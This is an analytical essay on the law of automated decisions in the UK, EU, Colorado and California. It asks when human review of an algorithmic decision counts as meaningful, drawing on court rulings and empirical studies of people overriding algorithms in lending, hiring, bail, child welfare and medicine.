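Suppose a loan officer costs £50,000 a year, or about £26 an hour. Reading all 3,000 monthly refusals for 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours and cost about £26,000. Reviewing only the 150 cases in which someone asks, at an hour each, would cost about £3,900. This saves the lender about £22,100 a month, but it leaves 240 mistakes in place even if one in five of the wrongly refused applicants asks. If officers reading every refusal would have caught every mistake, the lender saves only about £92 for each one left in place.

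An applicant who then owes £8,000 for a year on a credit card at 24 per cent, instead of on a loan at 9 per cent, pays about £1,200 more, while the lender saves £92 at her expense. The ICO gives this kind of imbalance as one reason for regulators to step in, since individuals often bear the cost of a bad automated decision. A business that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to check too little.

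### Legal uncertainty

Businesses also complain that unclear rules deter them from using lawful and useful systems. The ICO cites a survey by ANS, a technology company, in which 34 per cent of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. It also cites a TechRadar article reporting that 37 per cent of UK business leaders had no plans to bring AI into their workplaces, largely because the rules were unclear. Both figures concern AI in general, and a firm may blame regulation for a choice it made for other reasons. Uncertainty is also a reason to make the rules clearer, which can be done without making them less strict.

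The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members provide about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, wanted narrower and clearer rules. Its *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a response to draft regulations from the state's privacy agency, objects to more than 45 pages of requirements on automated decision-making and says the agency drastically underestimated the cost. It also asks the agency to hold off on requiring detailed explanations of decisions, because technologists still disagree about how meaningful such explanations can be to individual consumers.

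CalChamber wanted to limit opt-outs to significant decisions made without human involvement. One use it would exempt is software that spots missing parts of a benefits application so that a case manager can ask for them. The software makes no decision about the claimant, so exempting it seems reasonable.

The Chamber's broader argument is much weaker. The Chamber says that a decision is "by definition" not automated if a human can overturn it, and it counts a later appeal as proof. By that reasoning, the lender could exempt all 3,000 refusals from the rules by giving one officer the power to reverse them, even if that officer never opened a file. California's final regulations cover only systems that decide without human involvement, much as the Chamber asked, but they treat an appeal as a safeguard for people who have received an automated decision, which is surely correct.

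### The UK moves from prohibition to permission

UK law used to follow the original Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A controller can now make such decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it provides the safeguards, including human intervention on request.

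The lender therefore no longer has to argue that automation is necessary for a loan contract or get applicants' explicit consent. It can rely on its legitimate interest in deciding applications cheaply, unless the applicants' interests override it.

Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which the law calls special category data. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, the controller may automate it only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A life insurer that uses medical records has to meet one of these conditions. A lender that uses only bank data may have to as well, because bank statements can show union fees and payments to clinics.

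### How common automated decisions are

In 2024, only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digitised personal data reported making automated decisions, according to the ICO, compared with 10 per cent of those with at least 250 employees. Automation is more common in finance. In the same year, 75 per cent of UK financial firms used AI, and 55 per cent of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, though only 2 per cent of these were fully autonomous.

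The low figures depend partly on how organisations label their systems. The ICO notes that many call them "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that many of these systems keep some human involvement and so don't count as automated. Firms may also prefer a label that keeps them outside the rules, and a survey that relies on their own descriptions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

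The ICO reports that 91 per cent of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement, but the figure doesn't measure how strong those concerns are or what people would give up to have a person decide. Someone who worries about automated refusals may still choose a lender that answers in a minute.

The impact assessment estimates only the effects that the ICO's new guidance adds to those of the Act, so it can't settle whether people are better or worse off since the UK dropped the general prohibition.

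### Colorado repeals its AI Act

Colorado's legislature repealed and replaced its first AI law before it took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, describe the May 2024 law as the first comprehensive state law on AI. It would have required organisations to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and, for high-risk systems, to carry out annual impact assessments and run a risk management programme. Critics called the requirements unworkable and said they would stifle innovation and fall hardest on smaller companies.

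The federal government also opposed the law. A presidential order in December 2025 singled it out and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block enforcement, and the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had sought to join a challenge to a state AI law. The state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law, which relies on notice, correction and review on request.

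The 2024 Act required deployers to offer an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami say it contained no right to human review. The legislature removed most of the Act's preventive requirements and rewrote this existing remedy, so it did not simply replace prevention with review.

Review of individual decisions is a poor substitute for some of the requirements Colorado removed. Suppose an employer's system rejects older applicants twice as often as equally qualified younger ones. The 2024 Act would have required the employer to look for such a pattern. A reviewer who sees only one rejected applicant's file is unlikely to find it. Other laws may still prohibit the discrimination, but no one can enforce them until someone discovers it.

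### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. This bill is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission wanted to make the EU more competitive and cut compliance costs without weakening protection.

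The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which would have replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and left the right to human review in the third. The last column of the table shows a later version from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate.

| | Article 22 now | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council text, April 2026 |
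|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rule | People have a right not to be subject to significant, solely automated decisions | A significant decision may be solely automated only where an exception applies | Keeps the right and the prohibition |
| Contract exception | The decision is necessary for a contract | The decision is necessary for a contract, even if a person could make it | Article as now, but a recital says automation need not be the only way to decide |
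| Other exceptions | Authorised by law, or explicit consent | The same | The same |

The new opening rule would have changed less than it seems, because "allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" permit the same decisions when the conditions are the same.

The contract exception matters more. An EU lender of the same size could decide every application by hand with about 21 loan officers, so on a strict reading of "necessary" it can't use the exception just because automation is cheaper. The Commission proposed letting it use the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A lender has to decide whether to lend before it signs a loan contract, so the exception would have covered almost every credit application. The Commission also proposed that controllers choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but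 they would not have had to compare those systems with a loan officer.

### From the first compromise to the Council's position

The Council's first compromise text, from February 2026, seemed to drop the change. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also said that the proposal to weaken Article 22 was "no longer present".

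An amendment returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the second compromise text, sets out a version that keeps the prohibition and the three exceptions but moves the looser reading of "necessary" into recital 38. Recitals, the introductory text that explains a law's purpose, aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital could therefore give the lender much of what the Commission had wanted to put in Article 22, although a court might still insist on the ordinary meaning of "necessary".

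Some supporters of reform dislike this method. Criticizing the Council's GDPR changes in general, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. A business that wants certainty has good reason to prefer a rule in the article rather than a recital.

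The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concentrates on personal data, AI training and cookies, and doesn't mention Article 22. If the April wording survived, the Council will enter negotiations defending both the prohibition and the looser recital. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but the German objections it describes are mainly about cookies.

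Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the two sides in Parliament were still far apart in early October. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, so this one will almost certainly be late. Article 22 stays as it is until the package passes.

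### What EDRi and the data protection authorities reply

EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that the Commission's proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and make automation look normal in credit, employment and essential services. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban.

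EDRi raises a stronger objection, that the contract exception is circular. A company could design its service around an automated system, then cite that design as proof that automation is necessary. The lender might choose to advertise loans "in sixty seconds", then argue that it needs automation because no loan officer works that fast.

The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, adopted a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus in February 2026. White reports that it opposed a narrower definition of personal data. The definition matters for automated decisions too because, as EDRi points out, Article 22 doesn't protect people whose data fall outside the GDPR. The Council of the EU considered the joint opinion when it prepared the April text, but attributes the restored prohibition to requests from member states. White also quotes the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski,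 as wanting any changes to the GDPR to "actually clarify obligations" while keeping a high level of protection. The Commission's contract clause was clear, but it is much more doubtful that it kept the same level of protection.

### Can a remedy replace a limit?

The main disagreement is whether a remedy after a decision can replace a limit before it. Those who favour permission can point out that 2,700 of the lender's 3,000 refusals are correct. A rule that obstructs automation delays every applicant, while review focuses on those who think something went wrong. EDRi replies that this shifts the burden to individuals, who must object "after the fact". They may not know why the system refused them, and the lender has less reason to check its system before using it.

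EDRi is right about the burden, but a strict necessity test is a clumsy way to put it back on the lender, because the result depends on whether a person could make the decision, regardless of how well the system makes it. A lender with an accurate system and plenty of loan officers could fail, while one with a poor system might pass if nobody else could do the work. Article 22 also allows automation that a law authorises, so a government could authorise a system as bad as MiDAS, provided the law included safeguards on paper.

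The duties that Colorado repealed are harder to replace with review, because they required organisations to examine the system itself. The case for permitting automation is therefore stronger where the law also requires some checks in advance. UK controllers must still carry out a data protection impact assessment before a high-risk use of personal data. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will add duties to test and monitor systems used for credit and employment. If the Digital Omnibus loosened Article 22 before then, EU applicants would lose some of its protection without yet having the new checks.

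## When does a human's part in a decision count as real?

The right to a review in Article 22 of the GDPR, and in the UK articles that replaced it, covers only decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirms in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22.

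A lender could therefore pay a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal and describe its decisions as AI-assisted. If the law accepted that, the translator would lose her right to a review even though nobody had thought about her case. Regulators agree that a token check like this doesn't count, but they recognise one in different ways.

She could lose her right to an explanation too. In April 2023, in three cases about the taxi platforms Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision applies only if the decision is solely automated. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) argues that the GDPR's text also allows a broader reading, which the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. Metikoš thinks people also need an explanation when a person formally makes the decision but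 an algorithm plays a crucial part in it.

### Five tests of involvement

The EU's data protection authorities set the basic test in guidelines they adopted in February 2018, which Spain's authority, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. A controller can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies machine-made profiles "without any actual influence on the result" doesn't count. The guidelines mention both the person's authority and their effect on the result, but don't explain whether one is enough without the other.

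The AEPD turns the guidelines into questions about authority, training, independence and means. A prison officer who carries out a parole decision lacks authority because he cannot change the judge's decision or the algorithm's prediction of reoffending. Staff may lack independence if their employer limits how many results they can dispute, or has spent so much on the system that people are reluctant to question it. Means include enough time for each decision. In the AEPD's example, someone who must check 100 hundred-page reports a day would have to read 21 pages a minute.

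In March 2025 the Dutch authority published a longer set of questions for consultation, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and stressed that it is not a checklist. The authority interprets "all the relevant data" to include information the algorithm never had, such as an explanation from the person affected. An algorithm may treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, a mistake a person would spot quickly. The authority also distinguishes permission to overrule a system from the freedom to do it. In one example, a manager sees at once that a monitoring system has linked an alert to the wrong employee, but nobody has told him how to correct it.

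Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the final version of the Dutch document to 23 July 2025. The Dutch government announced it a week later in *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert, the final version still covers workload, genuine authority and override rates.

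The UK's test remains a draft. The ICO wants the person to do or have five things:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based

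These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

California's regulations have the shortest test. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision.

### What Uber said its staff did

The Amsterdam court had to apply the 2018 guidelines to a company that had people in the process. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber explained that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to look at facts besides the software's signal.

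A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court noted that the two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and it found "meaningful human intervention". On paper, Uber's procedure was stricter than most lenders' would be.

The appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference. It found that Uber had not shown the work of its team in Kraków to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. Uber gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before making a final decision. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the court also noted Uber's failure to make clear its employees' qualifications and knowledge. Three of the drivers won. Uber said it was disappointed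 that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and pointed out that the rulings concerned only a few drivers.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. BDK Advokati reports that the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. He therefore had no claim under Article 22, and he also lost his claim to information about the decision. An interview is fairly weak evidence, because the interviewer may have had no intention of changing the result. The number of suspected drivers the team cleared after looking into their cases would have been better evidence.

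In the Ola case, the drivers wanted information about the company's "fraud probability scores", earnings profiles and allocation of rides, and the court ordered Ola to provide it. WageIndicator reports no claim by Ola that its staff had checked any of the scores, profiles or allocations. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes at the two companies that the court treated as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers.

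These decisions happen too often for anyone to check each one. According to TaxiPoint, the court looked at Uber's pricing system as a whole and found that it affected drivers considerably, because successive decisions with financial consequences determine what they can earn. In a collective action against Uber, Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that the company still sets pay and allocates rides with no human intervention. The foundation commissioned a preliminary estimate, which found that hourly earnings had fallen for 48 per cent of the drivers in its Dutch data.

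Uber's August 2026 fine adds little to the 2023 ruling on how much a person has to do, because according to the CNIL nobody took part in the decisions that led to the fine.

### A clerk with 72 seconds

Suppose a larger lender uses the same system as the invented lender and gives its 400 daily refusals to one clerk before the letters go out. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each file. She has been trained in how the system works and can change any refusal with a click. Her screen shows the applicant's risk score and three months of bank data. The applicant's own documents, ten pages on average, are in a separate folder. She changes four refusals a day, although about 40 are wrong.

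She has the authority that the 2018 guidelines require, and probably the competence. But she would almost certainly fail their requirement to consider all the relevant data, because she would have to read 4,000 pages a day, or more than eight a minute, while also checking the bank data.

She would fail the Spanish test for the same reason, and more directly, because the AEPD asks whether there is enough time for each decision. If each file were only a page long, 72 seconds might be enough, and the result would change.

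Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal amount of time, so 72 seconds would count against the clerk but wouldn't settle the matter. It would also want to know whether 400 is a daily target, whether mistakes get her into trouble, and how often she goes against the system. It cites research on social media moderators who had only a few seconds for each post. The researcher concluded that the company employed them partly to suggest human control where there was very little. The clerk has some time to think, though not much.

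The UK draft sets a lower bar for the clerk. It doesn't mention time, and the data she should consider is the data "on which the decision was based", which could mean just the bank data on her screen. Suppose an applicant with the translator's pattern of income has uploaded a tax return. The clerk sees no income in three months and agrees with the system without opening the return. She should have opened it under the 2018 wording, but she may have done enough under the UK draft, although the ICO could still call her involvement a token gesture.

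In California, the lender could easily show that its reviewer understands the output and has authority over the decision. It would also have to show that she analyses other relevant information. Computer logs could provide decisive evidence of whether she does, if they recorded whether she ever opened the applicants' documents.

| Test | In the clerk's favour | Against her | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
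| EU guidelines, 2018 | Authority and competence | Can't consider all the relevant data | Not real |
| Spain | Authority and training | Too little time for each decision | Not real, unless the files are very short |
| Netherlands | Can change any refusal | Heavy workload and few changes | Doubtful without further evidence |
| UK draft | Sees the system's data for every file before the letter goes out | Her part may not be active enough | Could pass |
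| California | Understands the output and has authority | May not analyse other relevant information | Depends on whether she opens the documents |

Spain and the Netherlands apply the same Article 22, so their courts should in principle reach the same answer. The difference between the EU guidelines and the UK draft is more serious, because a lender could classify the same clerk's decisions as automated in Madrid and AI-assisted in London.

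The average of 72 seconds may also mislead. If the clerk spends 20 seconds on each of 350 obvious refusals, she has more than seven minutes for each of the other 50. This seems sensible, and 20 seconds may be enough to confirm that an applicant is bankrupt. But if the system picks the 50 files with the most uncertain results, the translator's file will be among the 350 and will again be missed.

### People the machine filters out first

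All five tests are easier to apply when one person looks at one result. Many decisions have several stages, and the researchers Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out in 2021 that this causes problems for Article 22. It can be unclear which stage is "the decision". An early automated stage can also rule out some outcomes before anyone looks, so a process may have real human involvement for some people and none for others.

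Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. Software ranks them and passes the best 100 to a recruiter, who reads each for 15 minutes and invites five people to an interview. The recruiter's work would satisfy any of the tests, but the recruiter never saw the other 900 applicants. If one in 20 of them would have made a good candidate, the software has excluded 45 good candidates, and the recruiter's override rate doesn't include those exclusions.

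The ICO's requirement that a person be involved in every decision deals with this fairly well, since it makes the 900 rejections automated. An employer also couldn't count the recruiter's help in designing the ranking as involvement. But if the employer excludes everyone without a driving licence, the software is applying a rule that a person set in advance, so the ICO wouldn't count the exclusion as a decision by the system. Those applicants might get no right to a review, even if the rule was foolish.

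A machine can also select people for closer attention. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch public bodies may do this without a specific law, provided they examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and keep re-examining it. A person must then meaningfully assess the case. In a letter to the tax office the following August, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added that selection must not automatically have other significant effects. If a fraud flag alone stopped a taxpayer's refund, she would be harmed before any inspector opened her file.

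According to the response from the tax office, the Belastingdienst, one of the authority's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office had not yet been able to prove that it did. As in the Uber case, an organisation that can't produce evidence of human checks is in much the same position as one where nobody checks.

The Dutch consultation document suggests mixing some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select into the cases that staff assess, so that staff don't trust the selection blindly. This would also help with the job applications. If the recruiter's pile included 20 of the 900 rejected applications without any label, the employer would learn whether the software was rejecting people the recruiter would have invited.

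### Authority or influence

Some businesses think formal authority to change a result should be enough. The simplest version is CalChamber's claim that a decision isn't automated if a human can overturn it. Before launching a system, a lender can check whether its clerk has that authority, but not how often she will use it. A test based on influence might also fail good systems. If all 400 refusals were right, a perfect clerk would change none of them, and her record would look the same as that of a clerk who never read a file.

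Critics reply that authority is easy to grant. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, told the Dutch authority that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". The court rulings are consistent with this view. In SCHUFA, the CJEU looked at how strongly banks relied on a score in practice. A clerk who follows the system in 99 per cent of cases may be relying on it as heavily as those banks did.

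The critics have the better argument, and testing is a practical answer to the objection about certainty. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends testing an algorithm together with its human assessors before using it and recording the results in the data protection impact assessment. The lender would then know how its clerk performs before having to defend any refusals.

It is harder to say what the lender should measure. The Dutch authority treats the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation. A minimum override rate would be a poor rule, since a clerk with a 5 per cent target could meet it by changing 20 files at random. Close monitoring can also make staff less willing to disagree with the system. In the Polish system for job seekers, a trainer warned advisers not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

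A more informative test is to have the clerk decide some cases before she sees the system's answer. Suppose she reviews 100 randomly chosen refusals this way, spending the usual 72 seconds on each, and approves 16. At that rate she would approve 64 of a day's 400 refusals on her own judgement, yet in ordinary work she changes only four. The score evidently determines the outcome in most of the cases where she would have disagreed with it.

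She may still be right to give way, because only about 40 of the 400 refusals are mistaken, so at least 24 of her 64 approvals would be mistakes. Article 22 depends on whether people influence the decisions, not on whether they defer too much to machines or improve the results. A clerk could therefore have a real part in the decisions and still make them worse.

Even a good result in such a test describes the clerk's work in general, so it can't show whether she thought about the translator's file. To show that, the lender needs a record of what she looked at and why she agreed, and the ICO expects organisations to document how a person was involved. This evidence would matter less if applicants could ask for a review whether or not the clerk's involvement was real. Colorado's law gives them that right whenever a system has materially influenced the decision, so a lender there gains much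 less by adding a token human check.

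## Does an operator's override improve the decision?

Using her own judgement, the larger lender's clerk would approve 64 refused applications a day, and at least 24 of those approvals would be mistakes. She would help people like the translator, but she would also lend to people who can't repay. Whether overriding is worthwhile depends on how many people are in each group and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

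### How often an override has to be right

Let *q* be the share of overrides that correct a mistake. The rest turn a correct decision into a wrong one. If operators make *N* overrides, they remove *qN* mistakes and add (1 − *q*)*N*, so the number of correct decisions changes by *N*(2*q* − 1). If *q* is below one half, the overrides add more mistakes than they remove.

Suppose the invented lender's operators override 200 of the month's 3,000 refusals, 90 rightly and 110 wrongly. Then *q* is 0.45, and the formula gives 200 × (0.9 − 1) = −20. The lender began with 300 wrong refusals and now has 210, plus 110 wrong approvals, for a total of 320 errors. If the operators had picked 200 refusals at random, they would have found only about 20 wrong refusals. They found more than four times as many and still added errors, because nine in ten of the original refusals were right.

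Counting errors treats every mistake as equally bad. If a wrong refusal instead does *k* times as much harm as a wrong approval, each correct override of a refusal prevents *k* units of harm, and each mistaken one causes 1. When a fraction *q* of these overrides are correct, overriding reduces total harm if *qk* > 1 − *q*, which is the same as *q* > 1/(1 + *k*).

| Cost of a wrong refusal, if a wrong approval costs 1 (*k*) | Share of overrides that must be right | Net result of the lender's 200 overrides |
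|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | −101 |
| 0.5 | 67% | −65 |
| 1 | 50% | −20 |
| 2 | 33% | +70 |
| 9 | 10% | +700 |

The same 200 overrides do more harm than good in the first three rows and more good than harm in the last two. When *k* is 9, even overriding files picked at random would break even. The condition changes for operators who turn approvals into refusals, because their mistakes are the more serious kind if *k* is above 1. They need *q* > *k*/(1 + *k*), so when *k* is 2, more than two in three of their overrides must be right.

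People will disagree about *k*. If the lender loses £400 in interest on a wrong refusal and £4,000 on a default, its *k* is 0.1. Adding the £1,200 that a refused applicant can lose by borrowing on a credit card for a year raises *k* to 0.4 and lowers the required share from 91 to 71 per cent. An operator may therefore override more often than is best for the lender's finances but less often than is best for applicants. A full calculation would also include the harm to borrowers who take on loans they can't afford.

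### Hiring managers who overruled a test

The best field studies of *q* are several years old and concern fairly simple scoring tools. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The study counted an exception when a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one from the same pool was not hired.

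The data cover 91,000 people whom 445 managers hired after the test was introduced. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because turnover was expensive. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks were spent in paid training. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who left about 6 per cent sooner. The comparison is between managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants.

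The firms had also measured output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and these data showed no sign that exceptions improved productivity. So they don't suggest that the managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

The study did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The data also omit job offers, so some "exceptions" may be cases where the green applicants had turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the pools with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. Among applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month, greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4 per cent longer than the yellows, and the second estimate is imprecise. The evidence against hiring reds over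 greens is therefore much stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows over greens.

### Bail judges

A lender sees repayment only from the people it approves, so it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. Bail judges, who decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, have the same problem, because only a defendant they release can miss a court date or be arrested again.

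Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how defendants would have behaved if the algorithm had decided whom to release. They used 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. If a judge releases almost everyone, researchers can observe how nearly all of that judge's defendants behave, so the study extrapolated from the more lenient judges.

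They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides only out of leniency would match the algorithm on this test. The comparison therefore removes the disagreement about *k* and measures only the judge's skill at predicting misconduct.

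Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it at similar rates to the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the court could not have identified them by their override rates.

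*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) gives a reason not to conclude that courts should let software decide bail. In its randomised trial, showing a judge the risk assessment did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model made them worse. The two studies used different tools and methods, and neither result can be applied to another court without checking. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also reports a 2025 finding that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations.

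### Child-welfare staff with a faulty score

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from a study of a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which both Green and the defenders of oversight cite. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016 they saw a risk score between 1 and 20, and for some of the highest-risk cases they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some of the inputs, so some workers had seen the wrong score.

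De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30 per cent of the others. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same.

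The recalculated score is only another prediction, so workers whose decisions agreed with it weren't necessarily right. Later outcomes are better evidence. Among the families workers investigated in that score range, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the system marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. The rate was 57 per cent for cases it had marked by mistake, so workers noticed some difference but still investigated most of them. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged them from dropping cases, and the study can't separate that effect from misplaced trust in the score.

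### People and AI together in experiments

Researchers know the right answers in experiments, so they can measure what field studies have to estimate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

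That average covers widely different results. When people were better than the AI, combining them beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. One set of researchers gave similar people an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI. People who are good at a task also seem to be good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

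The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong.

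Whether a lender gains from combining loan officers with a model depends on which of them decides now. A good model will probably help officers who make every decision themselves. But if the model already decides and predicts better than the officers, letting them override it will probably lower accuracy, unless they know something the model doesn't. An experiment in which the person and the model see the same photograph can't measure how much an officer would add by reading a tax return the model hasn't seen.

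*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a rough estimate of *q*. It combines ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including decisions about cancer diagnosis, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. In 100 typical cases, the person's first answer conflicted with a correct AI answer in 21 and with a wrong one in 13. People kept their own answer in 66 per cent of the conflicts where the AI was right and 80 per cent of those where it was wrong, which makes about 14 bad overrides and 10 good ones. That puts *q* at about 43 per cent, close to the invented lender's 45.

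### When the advice is wrong

Overrides can only help if operators notice the system's mistakes, and automation bias makes them miss some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

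The researchers used a simulated AI that made frequent errors, so the figures don't describe an ordinary clinic, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from a small group of studies. The studies that found automation bias had mostly used online workers with nothing at stake, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. Experts doing their real jobs showed much less bias or none.

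*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) fits that account better. Pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI help, they moved their estimate across a 25 per cent threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, so the AI caused nine more errors than it fixed. The study's automation bias rate of 7 per cent is 38 out of all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with bad advice must have been higher.

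Results with language models are mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which a model had low confidence. The model's help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. On these items, people who saw a wrong answer adopted it more often than not. In medicine, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning about written cases, although the model did well on its own.

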